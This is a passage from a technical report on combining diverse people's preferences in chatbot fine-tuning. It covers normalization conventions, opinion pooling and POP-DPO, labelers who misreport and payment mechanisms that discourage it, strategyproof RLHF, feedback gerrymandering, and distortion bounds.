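Argenziano and Gilboa also raise the awkward case of dividing a fine wine and an ordinary one between a connoisseur and a novice. The rule gives the fine wine to the connoisseur, who notices more differences between the wines. They reply that the novice could learn to appreciate good wine, and that over a longer period the rule might favor teaching the novice. This reply is less convincing for a chatbot that gives medical advice. An untrained user may be unable to tell a safe answer from a dangerous one, so counting noticeable differences gives that user the least influence, even though the dangerous answer may harm them most.

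The axiom fits chatbots poorly. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who had derived a similar result in 1975, points out that it assumes private goods and people who care only about their own share. A chatbot uses one policy for everyone, so developers can't change the answers for Ann alone. Ng suggests holding other people's utility levels fixed instead of their goods. The theorem then covers shared options, but we can no longer apply it using choice data alone.

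Also, people who waver between two answers probably do notice how they differ. Ben can easily tell an answer that encourages quitting a job from one that advises against it. If he picks the second only 70 percent of the time, he is probably torn.

A labeler can look more decisive by always choosing the same side. Argenziano and Gilboa (2016) say in *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market*, an earlier version of their argument, that people can't exaggerate their sensitivity because nobody can pretend to perceive what they don't. That may be true of tasting sugar, but not of labeling. They claim only that noticeable differences make comparisons between people meaningful, not that these differences are the right basis for ethics. Even if we accept noticeable differences as the unit, they don't measure who is better off, so they support the sum and not the max-min function.

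### Conventions that take the place of a comparison

Developers who don't want a person's consistency to determine their influence have several alternatives. Each uses a convention in place of the missing comparison between people's rewards, and each treats people as equal in a different respect.

| Method | Convention | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed range | Everyone's worst answer gets 0 and best answer gets 1 | Everyone has equally much at stake between their worst and best answers |
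| Equal variance | Everyone's rewards vary equally across the sampled answers | Everyone cares equally about the sample as a whole |
| Shared reference answer | One particular answer gets 0 from everyone | Everyone is equally well off with that answer |
| Ranks of policies | A policy's score is the share of all policies that a person likes less | An equally high rank gives people an equal claim |

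D'Aspremont and Gevers cover the fixed range in their later survey under the name relative utilitarianism. With only two answers, using a fixed range turns the sum into a majority vote, because everyone with a preference has a gap of 1 between the answers. With more answers, a third answer can decide between the other two, because someone who strongly dislikes it loses influence over the choice between them. Suppose again that Ann values A at 2 and B at 0, while Ben values them at 0 and 1. If Ben values a third answer C at −3 and Ann values it at 0, Ben's rescaled rewards are 0.75 for A and 1 for B, so A wins by 1.75 to 1. If instead Ann values C at −6 and Ben values it at 0, B wins by the same margin.

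Equal variance depends less on a single extreme answer but more on how a person's rewards are spread across the answers. Suppose one labeler loves five of ten answers and dislikes the other five equally, while another loves one and dislikes the other nine equally. If their rewards have the same range, the standard deviation is 0.5 of that range for the first labeler and 0.3 for the second. Equalizing the variance therefore makes the gap between a loved and a disliked answer 1.67 times as large for the second labeler as for the first. The result also depends on which answers the language model produces, as with Borda's rule.

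In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked each participant about 40 questions to learn how they weigh goals such as survival after a transplant and deaths on the waiting list. Multiplying all of a participant's weights by the same positive number changes none of the answers, so the researchers fix the scale by making either the weights or their squares add up to 1. Either convention works for one person, but the choice affects the result when we add several people's weights together. If one participant cares only about survival and another cares equally about survival and waiting-list deaths, survival gets 75 percent of the combined weight under the first convention and 71 percent under the second.

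Zilberstein and colleagues found that, judged by the combined preferences, the current US allocation policy achieves 0.66 of the best possible result and their own policy achieves 0.95. These numbers also depend on how they scaled each participant's weights, though scaling alone probably doesn't explain such a large gap.

A shared reference answer fixes the zero point, which the max-min function needs. For a chatbot, the reference might be a polite refusal, but a refusal may matter little to a user who can ask a doctor and a lot to one who can't. Max-min also favors the reference, which always scores 0, because another answer scores above 0 only if everyone prefers it to the reference. In the example with Ann and Ben, max-min picks A if A is the reference and B if B is. A shared reference doesn't fix anyone's unit, which requires a second reference answer.

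### Ranking policies instead of adding rewards

Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, use each person's ranking of whole policies to avoid comparing rewards between people. They object to adding rewards because doubling one person's rewards can change the winning policy without changing that person's preferences. For a single prompt with three answers, the possible policies form a triangle, and each corner is a policy that always gives one of the three answers. A person's rank for a policy is the share of the triangle's area made up of policies that the person likes less. This share stays the same if we change the zero or unit of the person's rewards.

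Familiar voting rules then apply. Borda's rule adds up people's ranks. Approval voting counts how many people rank a policy above some threshold. Quantile fairness maximizes the lowest rank, so it is a version of max-min that doesn't require comparable rewards.

In an earlier example, Ann values A, B and C at 3, 1 and 0, and Ben values them at 0, 1 and 3. Always giving B puts both people at a rank of 33 percent. Giving A half the time and C half the time puts both at 62.5 percent, and no policy gives the lower-ranked person a higher rank than that. Multiplying Ann's rewards by ten would not change this. The method still takes into account how strong each person's preferences are, because the ranks depend on Ann's reward for B being a third of the way from her worst answer to her best.

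Alamdari and colleagues prove that some policy always gives everyone a rank of at least 1/e, or about 37 percent, however many people there are and however much they disagree. The proof uses Grünbaum's inequality, a geometric result that any flat cut through the center of mass of a convex shape leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side, so the policy at the center meets the guarantee. For a single prompt, that policy gives every answer equally often, which ignores everyone's preferences. The researchers therefore search for the policy that makes the lowest rank as high as possible.

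The rules were tested on a simulated program that inspects five warehouses, one at a time. Each simulated person cares about some of the warehouses, and a random factor scales that person's penalties for incidents. The table shows how unequal the results were, measured by the Gini index, where 0 means everyone did equally well.

| Rule | Five people, one warehouse each | Ten people, random sets of warehouses |
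|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| Max-min | 0.29 | 0.21 |
| Borda over policies | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| Quantile fairness | 0.02 | 0.06 |

The sum came close to ignoring one person. But Alamdari and colleagues measured inequality after rescaling everyone's results to the same range, which treats the differences in penalties as meaningless. If a person with five times the penalties really loses five times as much, the sum should give that person priority. The experiment shows that the sum and the minimum are sensitive to scale, but not whether they should be.

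These rules escape dictatorship by giving up independence. Adding an answer changes the set of policies, which changes everyone's ranks. Language models can produce any text, and almost all policies over all possible texts give gibberish. All sensible policies would therefore rank near the top for everyone, and the ranks would hardly distinguish between them. Developers would have to draw up a list of candidate answers first, and their choice of candidates could decide which answer wins.

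## Pooling stated probabilities, and labelers who misreport

Park and colleagues also propose a way to combine preferences without fitting anyone's rewards. Each labeler states a probability for every answer to a prompt, and a formula pools these probabilities into one distribution. Each labeler's probabilities must add up to 100 percent, which puts them on a common scale. But labelers can still exaggerate, so Park and colleagues add a payment rule meant to make honesty the best strategy.

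### The pooling formula

Let P_i(a) be the probability that labeler i states for answer a. The pool is

$$P_\alpha(a) \;=\; \frac{\Big(\sum_{i} P_i(a)^{\alpha}\Big)^{1/\alpha}}{\sum_{a'} \Big(\sum_{i} P_i(a')^{\alpha}\Big)^{1/\alpha}}$$

At α = 1, the formula gives the average of the stated probabilities, known as the linear pool. At α = 0, Park and colleagues use the geometric mean of the stated probabilities, rescaled to add up to one, which is known as the geometric pool. At minus infinity, the formula takes the lowest probability stated for each answer, and at plus infinity the highest, and then rescales them to add up to one.

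In the earlier example, Ann values answer A at 2 and answer B at 0, while Ben values them at 0 and 1. If each states their probability of choosing A, Ann says 88.1 percent and Ben says 26.9 percent. The linear pool gives A 57.5 percent. With two answers, the geometric pool averages people's log-odds, which are 2 for Ann and −1 for Ben. The average is 0.5, which gives A 62.2 percent.

Stated probabilities could save a lot of labeling. A developer would have to ask Ben the same question about 80 times to estimate his 27 percent from his choices with a standard error of 5 points. Park and colleagues also point out that the method needs no assumption about how rewards produce choices.

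Pooling stated probabilities requires labelers to agree on what the numbers mean. Park and colleagues say a stated probability shows how much the labeler likes an answer, which is different from how often the labeler would choose it. Someone with a slight but steady preference for A might state 55 percent in the first sense and 100 percent in the second.

### What linear and geometric pools preserve

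Statisticians developed opinion pooling to combine experts' forecasts. *Fusion of Probability Density Functions* (2022) lists the properties of the main pools. The linear and geometric pools differ in most respects, but both preserve unanimity, which means that if everyone states the same distribution, the pool equals that distribution.

The linear pool gives a group of answers the same total probability whether we group them before or after pooling. Suppose Ann gives encouraging answers 80 percent and discouraging ones 20 percent, while Ben does the reverse. Both the linear and geometric pools then give each kind of answer 50 percent. Now suppose the encouraging answer comes in two wordings, to which Ann gives 79 and 1 percent and Ben gives 1 and 19 percent. The linear pool still gives encouragement 50 percent in total, but the geometric pool gives it only 25 percent, because Ann and Ben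 disagree about the wording. This is a drawback of the geometric pool for chatbots, which can word the same advice in many ways.

The geometric pool gives the same result whether people update on shared new evidence before or after pooling, a property called external Bayesianity. Suppose Ann thinks a claim is true with probability 0.8 and Ben with probability 0.2, and both then learn something twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Their probabilities rise to 0.89 and 0.33, which average to 0.61. If we average first and update afterwards, we get 0.67. The geometric pool gives 0.67 in either order.

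*Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports that no formula has both properties, except the trivial one of copying a single expert. It also relays several statisticians' objection that a pool isn't any one person's belief and so needn't behave like one. According to *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (2017), the linear pool is the only pooling formula that preserves unanimity and calculates the probability of each event only from people's probabilities for that event.

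The argument from evidence is weaker for preferences, because when people disagree about a poem, there may be no fact to learn. But external Bayesianity also matters for policy training, because the KL penalty multiplies everyone's preferred distribution by the same reference probabilities. If Ann and Ben each trained a policy on their own rewards, the geometric pool of the two policies would be the policy trained on their average reward.

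The geometric pool also gives every labeler a veto. If one labeler states a probability of zero for an answer, the pooled probability is zero too, whatever the others state. The same is true for every negative α.

### POP-DPO

To train a language model on pooled probabilities, Park and colleagues modify Direct Preference Optimization, the method that fits a policy directly to comparisons. They call the result Probabilistic Opinion Pooling DPO, or POP-DPO. It works with two answers per prompt:

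1. Pool the labelers' stated probabilities for the two answers, using the chosen α.
2. Draw one answer at random from the pooled distribution and record it as preferred to the other.
3. Update the policy on this comparison with the usual DPO formula, and repeat.

Only the first two steps are new, and at α = 1 they change little. Drawing an answer from the average of everyone's probabilities is the same as picking a labeler at random and recording that person's choice. Ordinary DPO already trains on this kind of data when a random labeler judges each pair, so POP-DPO with the linear pool has the same target as a pooled fit.

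The geometric pool does change the aggregation rule. If each labeler's stated probabilities follow the Bradley-Terry model, averaging the labelers' log-odds for a pair gives the average of their reward gaps. These averages are consistent across pairs. In the earlier example of three groups whose pooled choices formed a cycle, each answer has an average reward of 2, so the geometric pool gives 50 percent for every pair. A single reward per answer fits these probabilities exactly, and the policy maximizes the sum of the labelers' rewards.

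A small β magnifies the pooled preference for one answer, as it does with an ordinary reward model. At β = 0.1, with a reference model that gives both answers equally often, a linear pool of 57.5 percent for A produces a policy that gives A about 95 percent of the time. Park and colleagues tested personalized reward models and reward aggregation, but not POP-DPO.

### Does pooling probabilities match pooling rewards?

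Park and colleagues connect the two halves of their paper with a theorem. Suppose every labeler follows the Plackett-Luce model and all labelers' rewards share a lower bound. Then pooling the labelers' probabilities with a given α gives the same distribution as combining their rewards with the paper's exponential family at the same α and then applying the Plackett-Luce formula.

The proof starts from the Plackett-Luce formula. Let Z_i be labeler i's normalizing sum, the sum of the exponentials of that labeler's rewards over all the answers. Then

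$$P_i(a) = \frac{e^{R_i(a)}}{Z_i}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad R_i(a) = \log P_i(a) + \log Z_i$$

Substituting this into the pooling formula gives

$$P_\alpha(a) \;\propto\; \Big(\sum_i Z_i^{-\alpha}\, e^{\alpha R_i(a)}\Big)^{1/\alpha}$$

If every Z_i is the same, it cancels when we rescale the probabilities, leaving them proportional to the exponential of the combined reward, as the theorem requires. At α = 0, the Z_i cancel even if they differ, because each one multiplies every answer's geometric mean by the same factor.

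The proof wrongly treats all the normalizing sums Z_i as equal. It bases this on a common upper bound, although the theorem assumes a common lower bound, and neither makes the sums equal. Ann and Ben both have a lowest reward of 0, but their normalizing sums are 8.39 and 3.72. The sums can differ even when both bounds are shared. With three answers, rewards of (2, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 2) both range from 0 to 2, but their normalizing sums are 9.39 and 15.78.

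The table shows how often each method picks A in Ann and Ben's case:

| α | Pooled probabilities | Pooled rewards |
|---|---|---|
| −∞ | 69.3% | 50.0% |
| −1 | 66.8% | 54.6% |
| 0 | 62.2% | 62.2% |
| 1 | 57.5% | 69.3% |
| +∞ | 54.6% | 73.1% |

The methods agree only at α = 0, and in this example they move in opposite directions as α changes. At α = 1, pooling rewards is equivalent to averaging Ann's and Ben's probabilities with weights of 8.39 and 3.72. Pooling probabilities weights them equally.

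We can make the theorem hold by choosing zero points for the rewards, which choice data do not determine. If we subtract log Z_i from all of labeler i's rewards, each reward becomes the logarithm of the stated probability. Every normalizing sum is then 1, and the two methods match for all α. However, each labeler's zero point now depends on which answers were on the list.

### How a third answer reverses the first two

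Suppose the developer adds an answer C, which Ann values at 4 and Ben at 0. Their rewards for A and B stay the same.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann states | 11.7% | 1.6% | 86.7% |
| Ben states | 21.2% | 57.6% | 21.2% |
| Linear pool | 16.5% | 29.6% | 53.9% |
| Geometric pool | 23.1% | 14.0% | 62.9% |

With two answers, the linear pool favored A over B by 57.5 to 42.5 percent. With C added, it favors B over A by 29.6 to 16.5 percent. Ann still prefers A to B by the same odds, but she puts most of her probability on C, leaving only 13 points for A and B together. Ben puts 79 points on those two, so his preference determines their order in the pool.

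The order of A and B matters even though C comes first. If the developer later removes C, perhaps because it breaks a safety rule, and keeps the pooled probabilities for the rest, B will be more common than A. Asking Ann and Ben again without C would put A ahead of B.

Under the linear pool, Ann's influence over A and B in RLHF would depend on whether the language model happened to produce something she loves. The pool might be reasonable if people were choosing from a fixed set of options, since everyone gets equal influence and Ann chose to use hers on C.

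The geometric pool still gives the same odds of A over B as before. *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) describes the general property that removing some options and rescaling everyone's probabilities doesn't change the pooled ratios between the remaining options. Other values of α lack this property because the factor Z_i^(−α) depends on the whole list. Even the geometric pool keeps its ratios only if each person's odds between A and B stay the same when C appears, as Luce's axiom requires.

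### A labeler who exaggerates

Park and colleagues illustrate misreporting with the pool that uses each answer's lowest stated probability. One labeler's honest opinion of two answers is (0.6, 0.4), and everyone else's is (0.2, 0.8). The lowest probabilities are 0.2 and 0.4, which rescale to (1/3, 2/3). If the first labeler states (13/15, 2/15) instead, the lowest are 0.2 and 2/15, which rescale to (0.6, 0.4), the labeler's honest opinion. However many honest labelers there are, the first labeler can't raise the first answer's minimum above 0.2 but can lower the second answer's as far as necessary.

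Other pools are harder to manipulate. The table shows what happens if one labeler's honest opinion is 60 percent for the first answer and two others state 20 percent:

| Pool | Result if everyone is honest | What the first labeler must state to make it 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 33.3% | 86.7% |
| Geometric | 31.2% | 98.2% |
| Linear | 33.3% | Impossible; stating 100% gives 46.7% |

In a linear pool of N people, nobody can move the result by more than 1/N. In the geometric pool, one person can outweigh any number of others by stating a probability close enough to 0 or 1. With nine others instead of two, the first labeler would have to state about 99.99999 percent. Developers could prevent this by capping stated probabilities at, say, 99 percent, though a cap would also limit people whose preferences really are stronger than that.

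Labelers can manipulate ordinary comparisons too. In the earlier example, a pooled fit puts B first although 55 percent of labelers prefer A. If all of A's supporters pretended to rank B last, B's Borda score would drop from 0.725 to 0.45, below A's 0.55, and A would win.

There is little direct evidence that labelers misreport their preferences to influence a chatbot. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) cites crowd workers who lie about their background to get better-paid tasks, and weather forecasters who exaggerate the chance of rain. A contractor who labels a tiny fraction of a large data set has little reason to try to influence the model this way. The incentive is stronger for organized users, or for companies that share a model and know that their feedback shapes it.

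### Charging labelers for their influence

Park and colleagues' solution is to charge labelers for the effect of their statements on everyone else. It follows the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism, which economists developed for auctions and public projects. Choose a distance d between distributions, and let the pool p minimize the total distance to everyone's statements. Labeler i then pays

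$$c_i \;=\; \sum_{j\neq i} d(P_j,\,p) \;-\; \min_{q}\,\sum_{j\neq i} d(P_j,\,q)$$

The first term is the others' total distance from the actual pool. The second is what it would have been without labeler i.

Suppose labeler i wants to minimize this payment plus the distance between the pool and i's true opinion. The second term of the payment doesn't depend on i's statement, so i can ignore it. That leaves the pool's distance to i's true opinion plus its distances to everyone else's statements. If i is honest, the pool minimizes exactly this total, so i can't do better by lying, whatever the others state.

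In this example, Ann's true opinion is 60 percent, two others state 20 percent, and the distance is the squared difference in the first answer's probability. With this distance, the pool is linear.

| Ann states | Pool | Ann's distance | Ann's payment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 0.160 | 0 | 0.160 |
| 60% | 33% | 0.071 | 0.036 | 0.107 |
| 80% | 40% | 0.040 | 0.080 | 0.120 |
| 100% | 47% | 0.018 | 0.142 | 0.160 |

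Exaggeration moves the pool toward Ann's opinion but costs her more than she gains.

Park and colleagues prove that distances related to the Rényi divergence, another measure of how far apart two distributions are, produce their pools for finite α other than 0. For α = 0 they use the KL divergence from each statement to the pool, but the total of these divergences is smallest at the linear pool. The geometric pool requires the reverse order, from the pool to each statement. The proof doesn't cover the pool in their misreporting example, which is a limiting case with α at minus infinity.

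The guarantee depends on the strong assumption that all labelers trade money against distance at the same rate. If Ann cares twice as much about the distance, her best statement is 80 percent, not 60. A poor labeler and a rich one may value the same charge very differently, so the mechanism brings back the problem of comparing people, now with money as the common unit.

The argument for honesty also assumes that labelers want the pool to match their own distribution. Someone whose honest opinion is 60 percent for A may instead want the chatbot to give A every time. The distance then doesn't describe that labeler's interests, and the argument fails.

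The mechanism doesn't prevent coordinated lies either. Suppose Ann and Ben's true opinion is 60 percent and Cara's is 20 percent. If Ann and Ben both state 80 percent, the pool moves from 47 to 60 percent, and each of their totals falls from 0.027 to 0.020 because each one's lie makes the other's influence look less harmful.

Finally, developers normally pay labelers rather than charge them. Park and colleagues suggest that a government could impose the charge as a tax, or that a company could build it into labelers' pay. A company could pay each labeler a fixed fee minus the charge. The fee wouldn't affect labelers' incentives because it doesn't depend on what they state.

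### Customers who share a model

Payments are more natural when the people giving feedback are customers. In *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) consider groups, such as hospitals or company departments, that share the cost of one fine-tuned model. Each group submits a reward model and its number of members. The provider then maximizes the members' total expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model.

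Sun and colleagues prove that, without payments, groups can gain by lying in most cases. If a group's rewards aren't all equal and its lowest one is above zero, the group always gains by understating its reward for its least favorite answer. VCG payments, extended to include the training penalty, make it best for each group to report both its rewards and its size honestly. For common penalties such as the KL divergence, any other payment rule that guarantees honesty differs from this one only by an amount that doesn't depend on the group's own report.

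The mechanism tolerates some measurement error. If errors in the reward models are at most ε, a group of w members can gain at most 2wε by lying. But calculating each group's payment takes a lot of computation, because the model must be trained again without that group. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. Reusing checkpoints from the main training run requires no extra training but weakens the guarantee of honesty. Stopping the additional runs early keeps the guarantee but can produce negative payments.

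The mechanism was tested on Llama-2 7B with two imagined groups, one wanting harmless answers and the other humorous ones, and on a similar conflict over summaries. A group gained influence by overstating its size or exaggerating its differences from the other group, but its payment rose by more than it gained. The tests saved computation by selecting from a set of blended models instead of training a new one for each report. A formula also simulated the groups' behavior, so the tests confirm the calculations but don't show how real customers would act.

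The method works because the welfare function is a sum, so we can remove one group's contribution from it. Sun and colleagues note that the method doesn't extend to the Nash product or the max-min function. A developer who prefers those functions for fairness has no such ready-made way to get people to report honestly.

### The price of strategyproofness

A method is strategyproof if no labeler can gain by misreporting, whatever the others do. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study what must be given up to achieve this when labelers are not paid to report truthfully. In their model, labelers care about the final policy, not about how closely the pooled opinion matches their stated ones.

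They first show that existing methods for diverse labelers aren't strategyproof. One of their examples can be put in terms of warmth and detail. One answer scores 0.5 on both, and another scores 0.75 on warmth and 0 on detail. Ann cares only about warmth and Ben only about detail. The sum of their rewards is 1 for the first answer and 0.75 for the second, so the first wins. If Ann pretends to dislike detail as much as she likes warmth, the reported sum for the first answer falls to 0.5 and the second wins. Ann's true reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and Ben's falls from 0.5 to 0. In the worst case, a single strategic labeler can reduce average welfare almost to zero even though a very good policy was available.

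Kleine Buening and colleagues prove, however, that with k labelers, every strategyproof method achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare in the worst case. The proof uses the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory, under which a strategyproof voting rule must either follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two options.

Following one voter can greatly reduce the average reward. Suppose each of 100 labelers has a favorite answer worth 1 to that labeler and 0 to everyone else, while a compromise answer is worth 0.99 to everyone. A dictator's favorite gives an average reward of 0.01 instead of 0.99. Real labelers agree much more than this, so the loss in practice should be far smaller. The theorem doesn't apply to VCG, which avoids the dilemma by using money.

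Kleine Buening and colleagues get around the limit by assuming that each labeler's reward is a weighted sum of known features of an answer. They estimate each labeler's weights separately, then take the median weight for each feature, using cautious estimates where data are scarce. Exaggerating has little effect on a median. If three labelers give length the weights −1, 0.5 and 2, the median is 0.5, and it is still 0.5 if the third labeler claims 200 instead of 2.

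With d features, k labelers and n comparisons per labeler, the most a labeler can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to √(d/n), if the data cover the possible policies well. The loss in welfare has two parts. One shrinks like √(d/k) as labelers are added, ignoring a logarithmic factor. The other grows with k but shrinks as each labeler provides more comparisons.

Both guarantees require that a policy can adjust each feature independently. That seems unlikely for language, since a more detailed answer is usually longer. The welfare guarantee also requires the median to be close to the average. Suppose 60 percent of labelers give a feature a weight of −0.1 and the other 40 percent give it a weight of 1. The average is 0.34, but the median is −0.1, so the policy would avoid a feature that 40 percent of labelers strongly want. The median doesn't depend on how far each weight is from the middle,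 so labelers can't shift it by exaggerating, but strong preferences also count no more than weak ones.

Developers could instead train a mechanism to be approximately truthful, as researchers already do for auctions. An and Du describe systems that, during training, search for the most profitable lie and penalize the gain from it. They warn that the search can miss better lies, so a mechanism may look truthful in training and fail once people have a reason to exploit it.

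### When the truth comes out later

Honesty is easier to reward when someone can check the answer. Hao and Duan consider a navigation service whose users state probabilities for claims such as "this road is congested". The service combines these probabilities in a linear pool with a weight for each user and trains a language model on the result with DPO. It later checks the claims against road sensors and multiplies each user's weight by one minus a small constant times that user's average squared error.

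Squared error is a proper loss, which means that people minimize their expected loss by stating what they really believe. Users who want as much weight as possible therefore have no reason to lie. Some natural alternatives encourage misreporting. A rule that rewards agreement with the majority gives people a reason to copy it. Another rule might give a weight of 1 for errors up to 0.2, 0.5 for larger errors up to 0.5, and 0 beyond that. Under this rule, someone who believes the probability is 0.6 can double their expected weight from 0.3 to 0.6 by stating 0.8 or more.

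The choice of pooling method also depends on the loss. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022) describes a result by Neyman and Roughgarden that pairs each proper loss with the pooling method that guarantees the greatest improvement over trusting an expert at random. For squared error, that method is the linear pool.

Hao and Duan prove that over T rounds with N users, the total loss exceeds that of the best single user by at most 3√(T ln N / 2), so the average excess approaches zero. The median rule has no such guarantee, because it never shifts weight toward the most accurate user. But the bound takes a long time to become useful. With 50 users and weekly updates, it takes more than five years to guarantee an average excess below 0.25, which is the loss from always stating 50 percent. The actual excess may be far below the bound, and in their experiments the method identified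 the most accurate user.

This approach suits disagreements that come from error. For a question such as how people may discipline a pet, no later measurement will supply the correct answer. Treating the majority's or an expert's answer as the truth would reward people for predicting that answer instead of stating their own values.

### Honest labelers, chosen assignments

Truthful mechanisms also do not account for the person who decides which labeler sees which answer. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) shows that this person can influence a model even if every label is honest. Suppose past data suggest that Alice is stricter than Bob about health advice and Bob is stricter about politics. Giving Alice the one health answer and Bob the one political answer makes "unsafe" labels more likely on both than the reverse assignment would.

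Liu and colleagues tested this with existing human judgments of chatbot safety. They predicted each person's judgments from past ones, then assigned people to answers in a way meant to raise the number of unsafe labels, without changing anyone's workload, the number of judges per answer or the gender mix of each panel. In one split of the data, the trained model flagged 72 percent of new items as unsafe, compared with 16 percent when assignments ignored past judgments. In another split the increase was only 5 percentage points, and in a larger data set the effect was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

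In a second task, where people rated hazards in traffic videos, the researchers could push predicted ratings up or down by about 3.5 points on a 100-point scale. Making some assignments by a rule that ignores past judgments reduced this effect. For developers, random assignment is probably the simplest protection, and it requires no payments or assumptions about what labelers want.

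## What pooled comparisons reveal about welfare

Suppose from here on that a unit of reward is worth the same to everyone, so that people's rewards can be added. A developer who knew each person's rewards could then pick the answer with the highest average. But most comparison data are anonymous and may contain only one choice per person. Such data don't determine which answer has the highest average reward, no matter how many people take part.

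### How averaging choices hides strength of preference

Suppose 60 percent of people prefer answer a to answer b by a reward difference of 2, and the other 40 percent prefer b by 6. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the first group picks a 88.1 percent of the time, and the second group picks it 0.2 percent of the time. In the pooled data, a wins 53 percent of comparisons. But b has the higher average reward, by 0.4 × 6 − 0.6 × 2 = 1.2.

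A crowd in which everyone prefers a by 0.12 would also choose a over b 53 percent of the time. The two crowds produce the same data, but a is better on average for this crowd and b is better on average for the other.

The cause is the shape of the logistic function. Raising someone's reward gap from 0 to 2 makes them 38 percentage points more likely to pick their preferred answer, but raising it from 2 to 6 adds only 12 points. Halpern and colleagues note that the same problem arises with any nonlinear formula linking reward gaps to choice probabilities.

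Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that anonymous comparisons can't identify the ranking by average reward under any continuous choice model. In one of their examples, a third of people value long summaries at 4, medium ones at 1 and short ones at 0. Another third have the reverse preferences, and the rest value medium summaries at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries each have an average reward of 1.33, while medium ones have an average of 1. But medium summaries win 50.3 percent of their comparisons with each of the others, so a pooled fit ranks them first.

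In another of their examples, the winner depends on how noisy people's choices are. Two equal groups value three answers at (6, 1, 4) and (3, 9, 4), so the second answer has the highest average. If the data contain all three equally often, a pooled fit ranks the first answer highest. If everyone's choices become twice as noisy, it ranks the second answer highest, although nobody's rewards have changed.

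Shirali and colleagues also looked for such reversals in surveys by the Pew Research Center. For one question, 5,101 Americans said how likely they were to consider an electric car for their next purchase. The researchers estimated a reward for each reply in each of three political groups. "Not at all likely" had the highest average reward, but "not too likely" had the highest Borda score. The two rankings can therefore differ with realistic numbers, although the replies describe people's own plans rather than answers that everyone would have to share.

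Pooled choices also hide how unequal people's rewards are. If everyone is indifferent between a and b, each answer wins half the time. The same happens if half of people prefer a by 6 and the other half prefer b by 6. The average gap is zero in both cases, so the difference doesn't matter for maximizing the sum of rewards, but it does matter for the Nash and max-min functions, which take inequality into account. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines the related problem that a split may reflect lasting differences between people, the forced choices discussed earlier, or both.

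### How much welfare a rule can lose

A rule that can't always choose the best policy may still choose a fairly good one. Distortion measures how far the rule can fall short, as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility of the policy it chooses. A distortion of 1 means that the rule always achieves the best possible average utility, and a distortion of 3 means that it may achieve only a third of it.

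Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated this for RLHF. They assume that every person's utility for every answer lies between 0 and 1, and that a person picks x over y with probability σ(η(u(x) − u(y))). Here η measures how consistently people pick the answer with higher utility, and it is the same for everyone. The paper calls it β, but earlier sections of this report used β for the weight of the KL penalty. Since utilities differ by at most 1, η is the largest reward gap anyone can have between two answers. The number of people is unlimited, and each compares answers drawn independently from a fixed distribution.

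If each person makes one comparison and there are many possible answers, no rule can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\eta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

The proof uses an example in which pairwise comparisons can't distinguish a very good answer from mediocre ones. Take η = 6, and suppose 13 percent of people value one special answer at 1 and all others at 0, while the remaining 87 percent value the special answer at 0 and all others at 0.05. The strong preferences of the few exactly balance the weak preferences of the many, so every pair of answers splits 50–50, and no rule can find the special answer except by luck. The special answer has an average utility of 0.13, while the others have 0.0435, so the distortion is about 3.

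Nash learning from human feedback, which trains a policy to win at least half of its comparisons against any other policy, reaches this limit exactly. The proof is short. The logistic function is steepest at zero, where its slope is L = 1/4. Its average slope between 0 and η is ℓ = (σ(η) − 1/2)/η. Writing U for average utility, we get

$$P(x \succ y) - \tfrac12 \;\le\; \eta\,\big(L\,U(x) - \ell\,U(y)\big)$$

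because people who prefer x raise its share by at most ηL per unit of utility, while people who prefer y lower it by at least ηℓ per unit. The same inequality holds on average when two policies supply the answers. Now let x come from the Nash policy and y from the best policy. The Nash policy wins at least half the time, so the left side is at least zero and U(best) is at most L/ℓ times U(Nash). Writing out L/ℓ gives the formula above.

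RLHF without a KL penalty always gives the answer with the highest Borda score. That answer is guaranteed to do well only against the average sampled answer. The proof therefore has to use the inequality twice, and the resulting guarantee is the square of the one for Nash learning.

| η | How often people pick an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Best possible guarantee, reached by Nash learning | Guarantee for RLHF without a KL penalty |
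|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

RLHF's true distortion may be lower than the value in the last column. Gölz and colleagues show only that it is always higher than Nash learning's and grows at least as fast as η, which is about twice Nash learning's distortion when η is large.

Noise in people's choices helps reveal how much they care. When η is small, the logistic function is nearly straight across the range of utilities, so the share of choices an answer wins rises almost in proportion to its average utility advantage. When η is large, even people with fairly weak preferences choose almost without error, so the data show only which answer each person prefers. Older work on distortion assumes perfectly consistent voters, and under that assumption Borda's rule has unbounded distortion.

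Collecting several comparisons per person doesn't help if the rule ignores who made them. Gölz and colleagues prove the same lower bound for all rules that rarely choose a Condorcet loser, an answer that loses to every other answer by majority vote. Slightly changing the group sizes in the proof makes the special answer a Condorcet loser, although it still has the highest average utility. A rule that always maximizes average utility must therefore sometimes choose a Condorcet loser.

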